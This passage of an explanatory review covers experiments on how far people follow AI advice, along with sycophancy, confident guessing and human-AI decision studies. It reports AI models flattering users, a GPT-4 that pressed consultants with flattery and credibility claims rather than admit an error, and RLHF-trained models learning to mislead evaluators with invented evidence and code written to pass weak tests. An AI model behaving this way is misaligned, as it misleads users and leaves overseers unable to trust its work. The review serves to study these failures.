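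Moral advice is a different test, because people can judge it without an answer key. In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) used everyday dilemmas between self-interest and helping others. In one study, participants read AI-written advice that the researchers attributed either to an AI or to a human philosopher. Participants rated the philosopher as more trustworthy but were equally persuaded by both.

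In the next study, participants used a real chatbot that the researchers had set up to give either sensible advice or inappropriate, rambling advice. The quality of this advice made no difference to how much the chatbot's later advice persuaded them. Lack of feedback can't fully explain that result, since anyone could see that the rambling advice was poor.

A third study varied the reasons given for a recommendation. Good reasons made it no more persuasive than no reasons, while obviously absurd ones seemed to make it less persuasive. Landes and colleagues conclude that people judge each answer separately and accept it if it seems good enough. This check protects them from nonsense, but it would not catch a plausible argument that contains a mistake.

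Reasons mattered much more for the factual questions. In the third experiment by Jones and colleagues, conversations changed 42% of answers, while a one-line hint without reasons changed 17%. Perhaps people feel able to judge a moral recommendation for themselves but want an explanation for a claim about physics.

People's stated trust in AI is therefore a poor guide to whether they will follow its advice. *Patients' perception towards large language models in otorhinolaryngology, head and neck surgery* describes an experiment by Reis and colleagues in which people rated medical advice as less reliable and less empathetic when it was labelled as coming from an AI, although the text was identical. These lower ratings don't show that people would be more cautious about following the advice, because participants in the moral advice study were also more sceptical of the AI, yet it persuaded them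 just as much.

### A plain assistant against the experts

*Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) tested whether friendliness makes an AI more persuasive. In the study, 407 people in the UK read about a flood barrier in a fictional city. Experts recommended setting money aside for the project's risks, which would leave less for other public services. Participants voted on this budget, talked to an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and then voted again. The assistant always used the same prepared arguments claiming that the experts had exaggerated the risks.

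Between 54% and 60% of the people who first approved the budget rejected it after the conversation, depending on the version of the assistant. Only 9.5% of those who first rejected it later approved it.

The plainest version was the most persuasive. People's confidence in the experts fell by about 7 points less, on a 100-point scale, when the AI only added greetings, praise and emojis, or only explained the arguments through the person's job or hobbies. A version that did both was about as persuasive as the plain one. Neither feature had a detectable effect on the votes.

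People who said they knew more about AI trusted the assistant's competence less but were more likely to switch to its side. Yazan and colleagues suggest that these people may have overrated their ability to judge its advice.

The experiment doesn't show that people made worse decisions, because neither side was right. It also had no group that heard the same objections from a person. Some participants may have switched simply because they heard the case against the experts last.

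### The same record, a different adviser

The fourth experiment by Jones and colleagues did include human advisers, so it comes close to testing the dilemma's missing premise, that an unreliable AI has no more influence than an equally reliable person. The participants were American adults recruited online, and all received feedback. Some talked to GPT-5 and others to a fellow participant. The researchers decided which answer each adviser would defend.

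Across all conversations, people ended up with the AI's answer 83% of the time and the human adviser's 65% of the time, including cases where they had agreed with the adviser from the start. The first time an adviser disagreed with them, before either adviser had a record to be judged on, people took the AI's answer 83% of the time and the human's 50% of the time.

On the last question, an AI that had been right half the time persuaded 55% of people. A human with the same record persuaded 45%, and a human who had always been right persuaded 51%. With only 53 to 77 people in each group, these differences could be due to chance, but the human with a perfect record did not have much more influence than the AI with a poor one.

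The results support the dilemma in one respect. When the AI had been right every time, it persuaded 90% of people, so its influence depended on its record much more than a human's did. Being right added little to the human advisers' influence, perhaps because they explained themselves badly. Even when defending a true answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations (one said that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall), compared with about 5% for GPT-5. They resemble the man's brother-in-law more than his doctor, who could probably explain a correct diagnosis better.

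Being right increased the human advisers' persuasiveness more than GPT-5's. On the last question, the humans persuaded 65% of people when they were right and 33% when they were wrong, while GPT-5 persuaded 78% and 63%. The larger gap for humans could also be due to chance, but it would matter a great deal if it were real. In the earlier example of a hundred people with sore calves, where both advisers were right 60% of the time, these rates would mean that the human raised the group's accuracy from 70% to about 72%, while the AI lowered it to 66%.

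Part of the gap probably comes from people being bad at lying. Human advisers did worst when defending a false answer they had earlier rejected, persuading only 26%. They persuaded 43% when defending a false answer they had originally chosen. An honest but mistaken person may therefore be more convincing than the 33% suggests.

The more confident people were, the more they favored an AI adviser's true answers over its false ones. Pooling the experiments, Jones and colleagues estimate that someone who was 90% confident was 17 percentage points more likely to adopt the AI's answer when it was true than when it was false. For someone who was 50% confident, the difference was about 1 point. People usually ask a chatbot about things they are unsure of, which is where an answer's truth seems to have the least effect on whether they adopt it.

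### What happens when people object

Someone who suspects a mistake can challenge the AI. Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* reports that 72 consultants in the study of Boston Consulting Group staff mentioned earlier used OpenAI's GPT-4 to compare a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. The researchers recorded all 4,339 of the consultants' prompts.

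When a consultant questioned its recommendation, GPT-4 first gave more statistics to support it. If the consultant persisted, it apologised, flattered them and promised to be transparent, but kept the same conclusion. After further questions, it used a wider mix of tactics, including claims about its own credibility and talk of what "we" could achieve. It also described its errors as minor while apologising for them.

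Stephen Downes, who writes a blog about learning, objects that GPT-4 dates from 2023 and that the task may not have had a correct answer. He adds that a student with a sound analysis might also defend it against a professor. This criticism is reasonable, because a good adviser should defend a right answer. The important question is whether the AI gives up its answer more easily when the answer is wrong.

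In the transcripts collected by Jones and colleagues, models arguing for a false answer abandoned it in 8% of conversations, while models arguing for a true answer did so in only one of 1,467. A retraction was therefore an excellent sign that the AI had been wrong, but the lack of one was almost no evidence that it was right. GPT-5 never retracted an answer in 702 conversations.

Nearly half of the retractions concerned a single question, about a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day. The model had to argue that the starter reached half of its tenth-day size on day five, when the correct answer is day nine. Few false claims are so easy to disprove. An ordinary chatbot not instructed to persuade might retract more readily, but a person still can't assume that an answer is right just because the AI didn't retract it.

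### Judging a single answer

People who know nothing about an AI's record can still look for signs of doubt in its answer. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how well this works. They gave 301 participants AI answers to academic and trivia questions, with explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. They compared these estimates with the probabilities, normally hidden from users, that the models assigned to the answers.

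When one right and one wrong answer were picked at random, the models' own probabilities were higher for the right one about 75% to 78% of the time. People who had read the models' usual explanations favored the right one only 59% to 60% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. The models' probabilities contained useful information about their reliability that the explanations did not convey. On the academic questions, people also thought the answers were more accurate than they were.

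Long explanations, of roughly 60 to 115 words, made people more confident than short ones did, and short ones made them more confident than bare answers with only a statement of the model's confidence. The extra words did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. They picked out the right answer 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with bare answers, a difference that could be due to chance. The models in this study are now old, but current chatbots still usually explain their answers at length.

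Medical answers raise the same problem. For *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues collected 150 questions from a website where doctors answer questions from the public, and had GPT-3, a model from 2020, answer them too. Four physicians graded 44% of the AI's answers as low in accuracy. Laypeople who did not know where the answers came from rated as valid 95% of the accurate AI answers, 87% of the inaccurate AI answers and 81% of the doctors' answers. They said they were about equally likely to follow all three kinds of answer.

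Length can't explain this result, since all three kinds of answer averaged 40 to 47 words. But the doctors had written quickly and sometimes carelessly, and people found their answers harder to understand. Also, the participants were only imagining that they were patients.

GPT-3 is much less accurate than today's models, but laypeople still seem to have trouble telling good medical answers from weaker ones. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), physicians' ratings clearly separated three newer chatbots, while ten laypeople rated all of them favourably. The ChatGPT answers that physicians found more accurate tended to be harder for the laypeople to understand. Ten people are too few to prove much. Participants in *But it sounded confident* were very sceptical of inaccurate advice in some medical scenarios but often agreed with it in others.

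### Where feedback is missing

People find it easiest to trust an AI the right amount when they learn quickly and clearly whether it was correct. A programmer who asks why a program crashes can try the suggested fix within seconds. Jones and colleagues list fields where this is harder. Dietary and career advice, like the pension advice mentioned earlier, may take years to prove right or wrong, and disputes about history, politics or relationships may never be settled.

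Even quick feedback can mislead. Suppose that one sore calf in twenty is due to a clot and the rest are strained muscles, and that a chatbot always says the muscle is strained. Someone who asks about three sore calves over a lifetime has an 86% chance of seeing the chatbot proved right every time. The chatbot would look reliable even though it would miss every clot.

Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, studied a mistake that an investor might never discover. Participants chose between two funds that followed the same index. One charged less for each purchase and the other took a smaller share of the final value. For any given investment, one fund was better however the market moved. Suppose fund A takes 1 from each payment of 100 and then 5% at the end, while fund B takes 3 and then 1%. If the index stays flat, A leaves 94.05 and B leaves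 96.03. If it doubles, the investor in A has 188.10 and is probably pleased, although B would have paid 192.06.

A chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini raised the share of people who chose the better fund by 23.6 percentage points when it recommended that fund, and lowered it by 29.3 points when it recommended the worse one. Such a chatbot would have to recommend the better fund more than 55% of the time to help investors overall. An investor could not easily tell whether it did, because a fund's statement shows what that fund earned, not what the other fund would have earned.

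Without feedback, people can sometimes judge an adviser by how often it agrees with them. If the two make errors independently, someone who is right 70% of the time will agree with an adviser who is right 90% of the time on 66% of yes-or-no questions, but with one who is guessing on only 50%. To remove this clue, Jones and colleagues chose questions so that participants were wrong half the time and the AI agreed with them half the time. Their experiments may therefore make people look worse at judging an AI than they are in everyday life. But the clue is weak, at less than one extra agreement per five questions in the example above, and it disappears when people know nothing about the subject.

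### Warnings, sources and other remedies

In the fund experiment, some participants learned that the chatbot came from a bank that stood to gain from their choice, but it still influenced them just as much. A general warning that AI can make mistakes applies to right and wrong answers alike. If it lowers trust in all of a chatbot's answers, people will reject some good ones. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), which describes an experiment with 500 people on health information, argues that warnings should also make people more confident in judging when to rely on a chatbot.

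Stated uncertainty is more promising, because it can vary from answer to answer. Steyvers and colleagues found that people became less confident when an explanation began with "I am not sure" and more confident when it began with "I am sure". The researchers then looked only at cases where this wording matched the model's own probability. In those cases people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but their final answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate. Participants in those experiments agreed with the AI 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the AI was right on 39% of those questions.

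People can know that an answer is doubtful without having a better one. The man with the sore calf is better off than these participants because he can go to a clinic if the chatbot's answer comes with a warning that it may be wrong. Such warnings should help most where people have a safe alternative like this.

The way an AI's uncertainty is displayed also affects how people use its answers. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) tested displays at different levels of detail. Marking uncertainty word by word made people agree with the AI more often without helping them find its errors. Marking it for each relationship described in the answer led people to click fewer links and search the web less, apparently because they relied on the AI's own uncertainty markings. A single rating for the whole answer made people less confident in their own final answers.

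Sources have a similar drawback. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), summarising earlier experiments, notes that access to sources may help people spot wrong answers, but that citations can also raise trust in answers they barely support. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) reports that people tend to trust answers with references even when the references are irrelevant or invented. Reading the sources does not fully solve this. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people who checked claims against retrieved passages were more confident than people who saw only an AI explanation, whether or not they judged the claim correctly. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), a study of 46 physicians, suggests that doctors can also trust AI too much.

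Another approach is to make people think before they accept advice, for example by having them answer first. According to *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, such measures may reduce overreliance but take effort. Answering first is probably not enough. Everyone in the experiments by Jones and colleagues committed to an answer before seeing the advice, and without feedback the adviser that had always been wrong still changed 89% of the answers people were unsure of. People who enjoy thinking hard were somewhat more resistant. A typical difference in this trait (one standard deviation) went with about 4 percentage points less persuasion. Self-reported expertise in the subject gave no protection.

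Walsh repeats the consulting study's advice to check facts outside the chat, have a separate AI criticise the answer, and ask the chatbot for a neutral, academic tone. The flood-barrier experiment gives a reason to doubt the last suggestion, since the plain assistant was the most persuasive. Checking facts outside the chat is safer because the user can weigh what they find without the chatbot's counterarguments.

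Published error rates could replace some of the missing feedback. Jones and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people relied more on AI systems described as more accurate. A health service could collect thousands of messages about sore legs, compare a chatbot's answers with the eventual diagnoses, and publish how many clots it missed, which the man could never learn from his own case.

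## Tests of models: sycophancy and confident guessing

How a developer trains a chatbot largely determines how often it is wrong and how convincing it is when it is wrong. The two habits that matter most are sycophancy and confident guessing. A sycophantic model tends to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. In confident guessing, a model that lacks the answer makes one up and states it as fact. Ordinary training can produce both habits, even if nobody wants a misleading chatbot.

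### How preference training works

Developers train a chatbot in stages. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company takes a model that has already learned from large amounts of text and trains it to imitate ideal replies written by people or other models. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies, the company's system scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The score combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.

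Preference training supplies one of these signals. Raters compare two answers to the same message and choose the one they prefer. Paying people to score every answer would cost too much, so developers train a second model, called a preference model, to predict the raters' choices and use it to score the answers. If the raters often miss a certain kind of mistake, the preference model will probably miss it too, and the chatbot can make that mistake and still score well.

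Suppose training a chatbot to answer questions about sore legs could produce either a hesitant version, which admits doubt and is right 80% of the time, or a confident version, which never admits doubt and is right 60% of the time. Raters who cannot check the answers approve 80% of the confident ones and 50% of the hesitant ones, whether or not they are right. Raters who can check approve only the right answers.

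| Version | Approval if nobody checks | Approval if raters check everything |
|---|---|---|
| Confident, right 60% of the time | 80% | 60% |
| Hesitant, right 80% of the time | 50% | 80% |

If nobody checks the answers, training favours the confident version, even though it is wrong twice as often. When a patient has a clot, confidently calling it a strain has an 80% chance of approval, while hesitantly saying it may be a clot has a 50% chance.

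Reversing this may take a lot of checking. If raters check a fraction *q* of the answers, they approve 0.8*q* + 0.5(1 − *q*) of the hesitant version's answers and 0.6*q* + 0.8(1 − *q*) of the confident version's. The two approval rates are equal when *q* is 0.6, so raters would have to check more than 60% of the answers before training favoured the more accurate version.

Real training is probably less harsh than this, because raters who can't look anything up still notice some mistakes. Rewarding approval also doesn't penalise truth, since a confident right answer scores as well as a confident wrong one. The damage comes on questions the model can't answer correctly, because there it can raise its score only by sounding better.

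### Do raters prefer agreement?

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) gave the first broad evidence that commercial chatbots were sycophantic. They tested five models, including GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2. The models often gave up correct answers when a user replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of the questions. By contrast, the GPT-4 used by the Boston consultants argued harder when they objected. If a user suggested a wrong answer while saying they were unsure of it, accuracy fell by up to 27%. When a user credited a famous poem to the wrong poet, models that could name the real author still discussed it as the wrong poet's work.

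Sharma and colleagues examined whether raters had encouraged sycophancy, using 15,000 pairs of answers from human preference data that Anthropic had collected. GPT-4 labelled the answers for 23 features, such as how truthful or assertive they were. A statistical model then used the labels to predict which answer the rater had chosen, and was right 71.3% of the time. Agreement with the user's beliefs was among the features that best predicted the raters' choices. But no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, and raters also favoured truthful answers.

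In a second test, closer to the example of the two versions, the researchers collected 266 common misconceptions and, for each one, compared a well-written answer that agreed with it and an answer that corrected it. The preference model used to train Claude 2 rated the agreeing answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually rated a correction with an explanation above the agreeing answer, but for the hardest misconceptions it rated the agreeing answer higher 45% of the time. Human raters without internet access also usually preferred the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They made mistakes because they found some of the false answers convincing, not out of vanity, since the misconceptions were someone else's.

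Training on these preferences had mixed effects. When the researchers had a model write up to 32 drafts and kept the one the preference model scored highest, the chosen answers repeated users' mistakes less often. But this kind of sycophancy increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning. The model was already sycophantic before that stage, so earlier stages must also have contributed.

Later work has weakened the case against the raters. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examines three large preference datasets and accounts for whether the user's claim deserved agreement. Preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common and the difference varied between datasets. The difference was often largest where agreement was appropriate. So preference data can push a model towards undue agreement on some subjects, but it doesn't train models to flatter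 users in general.

### Training that fooled the evaluators

A sycophantic answer pleases someone who already has an opinion, but preference training could also teach a model to convince people who have none. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this directly in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual technical name for this kind of training.

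The researchers gave evaluators three minutes to judge a model's answer to a question about a long passage, or ten minutes to judge a program it had written, and paid them more for correct judgements. They then compared the evaluators' judgements of the model's work from before and after its training. The table's last two columns cover only questions that the model got wrong both times.

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
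|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, preference model built for the task | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general preference model | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, the model's work was hardly more correct. People approved more of it because they accepted more of its mistakes, although they spent at least as long checking as before. On the reading questions, the trained model invented more believable evidence and stopped contradicting itself halfway through an argument. On the programming task, it learned to write tangled programs that passed the simple tests people tended to run. One such program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the full set, but people could more easily see that it was wrong.

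Other researchers often cited this study as evidence that ordinary training could make a model more misleading. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the training had been far from ordinary. On the reading task, the preference model was never given the passage, so it could score arguments only on how good they sounded. The model in training was given only the beginning of the passage, which in 86% to 88% of cases didn't contain enough information to answer the question. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, the model picked the same answer letter about 98% of the time and made up support for it.

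Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the whole passage, switched to a newer model and made some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, reversing the original result. However, they repeated only one of the three set-ups and did not rerun the experiment with human evaluators. When they withheld the passages but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance. It no longer fell as the reward rose, though, so the missing passages don't fully explain the original result.

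Wen and colleagues replied that limited information is realistic because people who rate answers often lack time to read a long document. That is a fair point about some raters, but a developer would normally try to avoid training a model on questions it has no way to answer, so the original figures are a poor guide to how much ordinary training misleads people. Together, the two studies still fit the earlier example well. A grader that couldn't check the answers rewarded arguments that sounded good, and accuracy improved greatly once the grader could see the passage.

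### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The critics don't dispute that training on feedback can reward misleading answers. They note that this has already happened in products trained on feedback from users, who, unlike paid raters, aren't asked to check anything.

The best-documented case of sycophancy is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered people and, by OpenAI's account, also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

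The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. It also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked like an improvement when OpenAI tested it alone. The company believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

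OpenAI's automated tests had generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Such a trial is a bad way to detect sycophancy, because users tend to like sycophantic models. None of the checks before launch measured sycophancy specifically. Some of the company's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reaction and launched it.

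By Sunday 27 April the company could see something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It also promised to test for sycophancy before future launches and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch, even when user trials look good.

This partly supports Stafford's optimism, since the correction took only a few days. But the flattery was obvious enough for people to notice. A slight bias towards reassuring answers about health could pass the same trials, and a user glad to hear that his calf was only strained would probably give the answer a thumbs-up. The update also rolled out in only two days, and OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* puts ChatGPT's audience at the time at 500 million people a week.

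### Warmth and accuracy

A developer can make a model less accurate without using preference data. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, trained five models, including GPT-4o, to imitate friendlier versions of real chatbot replies. GPT-4o had written these versions under instructions to keep the meaning and factual accuracy of the original replies. The researchers then asked the original and the warm models questions with known answers.

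The warm models made more mistakes than the original models on all four sets of questions. The increase was 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common falsehoods, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. After adjusting for differences between models and tasks, the average increase was 7.4 points, but the paper's summary gives a range of 10 to 30. The original models were wrong on 4% to 35% of the questions, depending on the task, so even 7 points is a large change.

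The gap between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness. It was 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief, and 12.1 when they also expressed an emotion. Oxford Internet Institute's *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026) gives the example of the myth that coughing can stop a heart attack. Most models call it a hoax, but a warm one might call it "fascinating". If a man writes that he feels low and thinks he has only strained his calf, both statements could make a warm model more likely to agree with him.

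Two checks suggest that warmth itself made the models' answers worse. The researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style, and these did about as well as the originals or better. The warm models also scored about as well as before on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest model scored lower on general knowledge. Published scores can therefore miss the problem. A company could make its chatbot friendlier, run the usual tests, find no change, and release a model that gives worse medical answers.

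Companies may use more careful methods than this experiment did, and messages that combine a factual question with a personal disclosure may be fairly rare. Simply instructing a model to be warm had a smaller and less consistent effect. In the flood-barrier experiment described earlier, friendliness didn't make an AI more persuasive. Warmth may therefore do harm mainly by making the advice less accurate, while people follow it as often as before.

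### How agreement misleads users

*From Preference Data to Personalization* cites research by Cheng and colleagues showing that users can prefer and trust sycophantic advice about their relationships with other people, even though they could protect themselves by choosing advisers who disagree with them when they are wrong. This preference gives developers a commercial reason not to fix sycophancy. It also fits the conspiracy experiments, where the misleading AI gained more trust than the debunking one.

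Even a user who reasons perfectly can become confident in a false conclusion if he doesn't realize that a chatbot is sycophantic. Suppose the man tells the chatbot he is 60% sure that he has strained a muscle. He thinks the chatbot is right 80% of the time whatever he says, but in fact it agrees with everyone. Under Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a probability on new evidence, he should multiply his odds of a strain by 0.8/0.2 = 4 after each confirmation. His odds start at 1.5 to 1. One confirmation raises his confidence to 86%, and three, in separate conversations that he treats as independent, raise it to 99%. He would reach the same figure if he had a clot, because the chatbot would still agree with him.

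Being suspicious reduces the error without removing it. Suppose he thinks the chatbot is equally likely to be the kind he hopes for or the kind that agrees with everyone. The first confirmation should then raise his confidence from 60% to only 69%. That update is correct given what he knows, but if the chatbot is the agreeable kind, he has gained nine percentage points of confidence from an answer that contained no information about his leg.

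He can do better by asking without giving his own view. He could also ask again in a new conversation, this time saying he suspects a clot. If the chatbot agrees both times, he can ignore both answers.

It is hard to say whether sycophancy is falling. Sharma and colleagues tested models from 2023 and Ibrahim and colleagues modified models from 2024, using different questions and definitions, so their results can't show a trend. GPT-4 was the least easily swayed by users' suggestions in the 2023 tests, which suggests that models could differ a good deal even then. Developers now have more reason to test for sycophancy, but promises to test don't show whether it has fallen.

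### Why tests reward guessing

Confident guessing has a simpler cause, and researchers have measured it repeatedly on current models. Kalai and colleagues blame training and tests that reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. Suppose two models can each answer 60 of 100 test questions without guessing. On the other 40, one responds "I don't know", while the other guesses and gets 8 right. If the test counts only right answers, the guesser wins by 68 to 60. If the test also deducts a point for each wrong answer, the guesser scores 68 − 32 = 36, and the other model still scores 60.

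In general, if a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses *k* points, a guess with probability *p* of being right has an expected score of *p* − *k*(1 − *p*). Guessing therefore raises the expected score only when *p* is greater than *k*/(1 + *k*). With no penalty, the model should guess whenever it has any chance of being right, but with a penalty of one point, it should answer only when it is more likely than not to be right.

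Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that tests AI models independently, made the same criticism of existing tests and introduced AA-Omniscience, which penalizes wrong answers. At its launch, all but three of the models tested were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one to a difficult question. According to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy on this test now makes up 10% of the overall score it uses to rank models, and avoiding wrong guesses makes up another 5%. Under this scheme, the guesser in the example would gain 0.8 points for its extra right answers and lose 5 for its wrong ones.

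### Two very different hallucination rates

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* has 3,000 questions in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering. It defines the hallucination rate as the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and cases where the model declined to answer. In November 2026 the firm reported rates of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at its maximum effort setting and 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. So when it did not answer correctly, GPT-6.2 Astra was much more likely than Gemini 4 Argon to give a wrong answer instead of a partial answer or none.

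GPT-6.2 Astra's hallucination rate of 59% is the share of wrong answers among the questions it didn't get right, not among all questions. A model with the same rate that answered 75% of the questions correctly would be wrong on about 15% of all questions. Claude Fable 5.2, which led the test, also guessed often when it didn't know the answer. It answered 79% correctly and had a net score of 67, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. It was therefore wrong on about 12% of all questions, out of the 21% it didn't get right, so its hallucination rate must have been roughly 57%.

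A low hallucination rate doesn't prove that a model can answer many questions correctly either. In an earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis found the lowest rate, 1%, in MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. A model that declined to answer every question would score 0%. Anyone choosing an adviser needs both the hallucination rate and the accuracy.

Developers' own figures can measure something different from what outside testers measure. On the day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Fortune (2026) found that the company's announcement first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2% and later 2%. In the same month, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported 51% for the same model. OpenAI and Artificial Analysis can't have been measuring the same thing, and a buyer who saw only OpenAI's figures would have a very different idea of the model from one who saw the 51%.

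The rates have often fallen from one model to the next. GPT-6 Astra's 51% was down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with no loss of accuracy. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reported that the model's rate was 38 percentage points lower than its predecessor's. When GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy on the test, the lowest rate Artificial Analysis had found was 17%. In October 2026 the firm removed questions that had become too easy, so the newest figures aren't strictly comparable with older ones. GPT-6.2 Astra's 59% therefore doesn't show that OpenAI's models have become worse since September.

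The gap between 59% and 4% shows that confident guessing is avoidable in language models. How much it matters in practice depends on how persuasive the model is. The persuasive chatbot in the earlier example was right about 60 of 100 sore calves, always gave an answer, and lowered people's accuracy from 0.70 to 0.62. Suppose it declined to answer some of the cases it would have got wrong, and people then kept their own view. If it still gave a wrong answer in 59% of the cases it would have got wrong, people's accuracy would be about 0.70, the same as without advice. At 4%, their accuracy would rise to 0.81.

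This calculation assumes that the chatbot would still give all its right answers and that its remaining mistakes would be spread evenly. It also assumes that a model that answers "I don't know" to an obscure question about tax law will do the same when someone describes a sore leg and leaves out the flight. A test of factual recall can't establish that, because the model may have all the medical knowledge it needs and still fail to detect that a fact about the patient is missing.

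## Decision experiments: people, AI and the two together

In decision experiments, people make decisions with an AI's help, and researchers compare their accuracy with that of people working alone and of the AI working alone. The results reflect both how often the AI is right, which tests of models measure, and how much it persuades people, which persuasion experiments measure.

People who consult an AI can do worse than the better of the two would alone, or worse than either would alone, and these results are easy to confuse. Suppose a hundred people with sore calves have to decide whether they need a scan. On their own, 70 would decide correctly, and a chatbot would get 80 of the cases right. If 75 decide correctly after consulting the chatbot, they do worse than the chatbot alone but better than they would have without it. If only 65 do, they would have done better without the chatbot.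 Experiments often find the first result. The second is rarer, but it is a much stronger reason not to rely on the AI.

### The average of 106 experiments

The usual starting point is *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which combines 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The experiments scored performance in different ways, so the paper converts each difference in performance to Hedges' *g*, the gap between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores. If individual scores typically differ from the average by 10 points, a *g* of 0.5 is a gap of 5 points.

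| Experiments | People with AI, compared with people alone | People with AI, compared with the better party |
|---|---|---|
| All | +0.64 | −0.23 |
| Making decisions | +0.65 | −0.27 |
| Creating content | +0.52 | +0.19 |
| AI stronger alone | +0.73 | −0.53 |
| People stronger alone | +0.39 | +0.39 |

On average, people with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, but clearly better than people alone. They also did much better than whichever was weaker alone (*g* = 1.14), so they did not normally do worse than both, although this may have happened in some experiments.

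The last row of the table is good evidence for the dilemma. People usually did better with the AI than without it, even when it was less accurate than they were. By the earlier formula, they must have adopted its right answers much more readily than its wrong ones. But these experiments mostly used older kinds of AI that gave a verdict or a prediction without arguing for it, so they provide little evidence about persuasive advisers.

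When people created something, such as a text or an image, they and the AI together did slightly better than the better of the two alone. Only 34 of the 370 results came from such tasks, and this gain could be due to chance, though the difference between creative and decision tasks probably isn't. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work includes routine parts that an AI can fill in, whereas in most decision experiments the person and the AI each made the whole decision and the person then chose between the two answers. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation made no detectable difference on average.

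### Knowing when to follow the AI

An experiment by Cabrera, Perer and Hong, which the analysis includes, suggests why people working with an AI did better than either alone when the people were stronger than the AI, but not when they were weaker. The AI was right 73% of the time on each of two tasks. People recognised fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy alone and 69% with the AI, which was still worse than the AI alone. On photographs of birds, people were 81% accurate alone and 90% accurate with the AI, better than either alone.

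Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. The earlier formula is consistent with this. Suppose people judging hotel reviews followed the AI blindly in 78% of disagreements, switching as often when it was wrong as when it was right. Their accuracy would be 0.55 + 0.78 × (0.73 − 0.55) = 0.69, which is what the experiment found. Other combinations of switch rates would give the same figure, so this does not prove that they switched blindly. In the bird task, however, people using the AI were more accurate than either people or the AI alone. Blind switching cannot produce that result, so these people must have had some ability to tell when the AI was wrong.

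The man with the sore calf is more like someone reading hotel reviews than someone identifying birds, because he knows too little about clots to choose well among an AI's answers. Whether the AI's advice helps him therefore depends almost entirely on whether it is more accurate than he is.

### What changed with generative AI

The same researchers repeated the exercise for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), using AI agents to find, read and summarise the studies. By October 2026 they had 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (*g* = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 54 experiments, because most researchers didn't test the AI by itself. Leaving out eight unusual experiments reduced the loss to 0.20.

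Generative AI improved people's performance by a wide margin when it was stronger than they were, but not when it was weaker. In the older experiments covered by the earlier analysis, people gained a good deal even from a weaker AI. Perhaps people find it harder to ignore the mistakes of a system that writes fluent explanations, as the persuasion experiments would suggest. But the new experiments also differ from the old ones in their tasks and participants, and the new analysis cannot show which of these differences explains the result.

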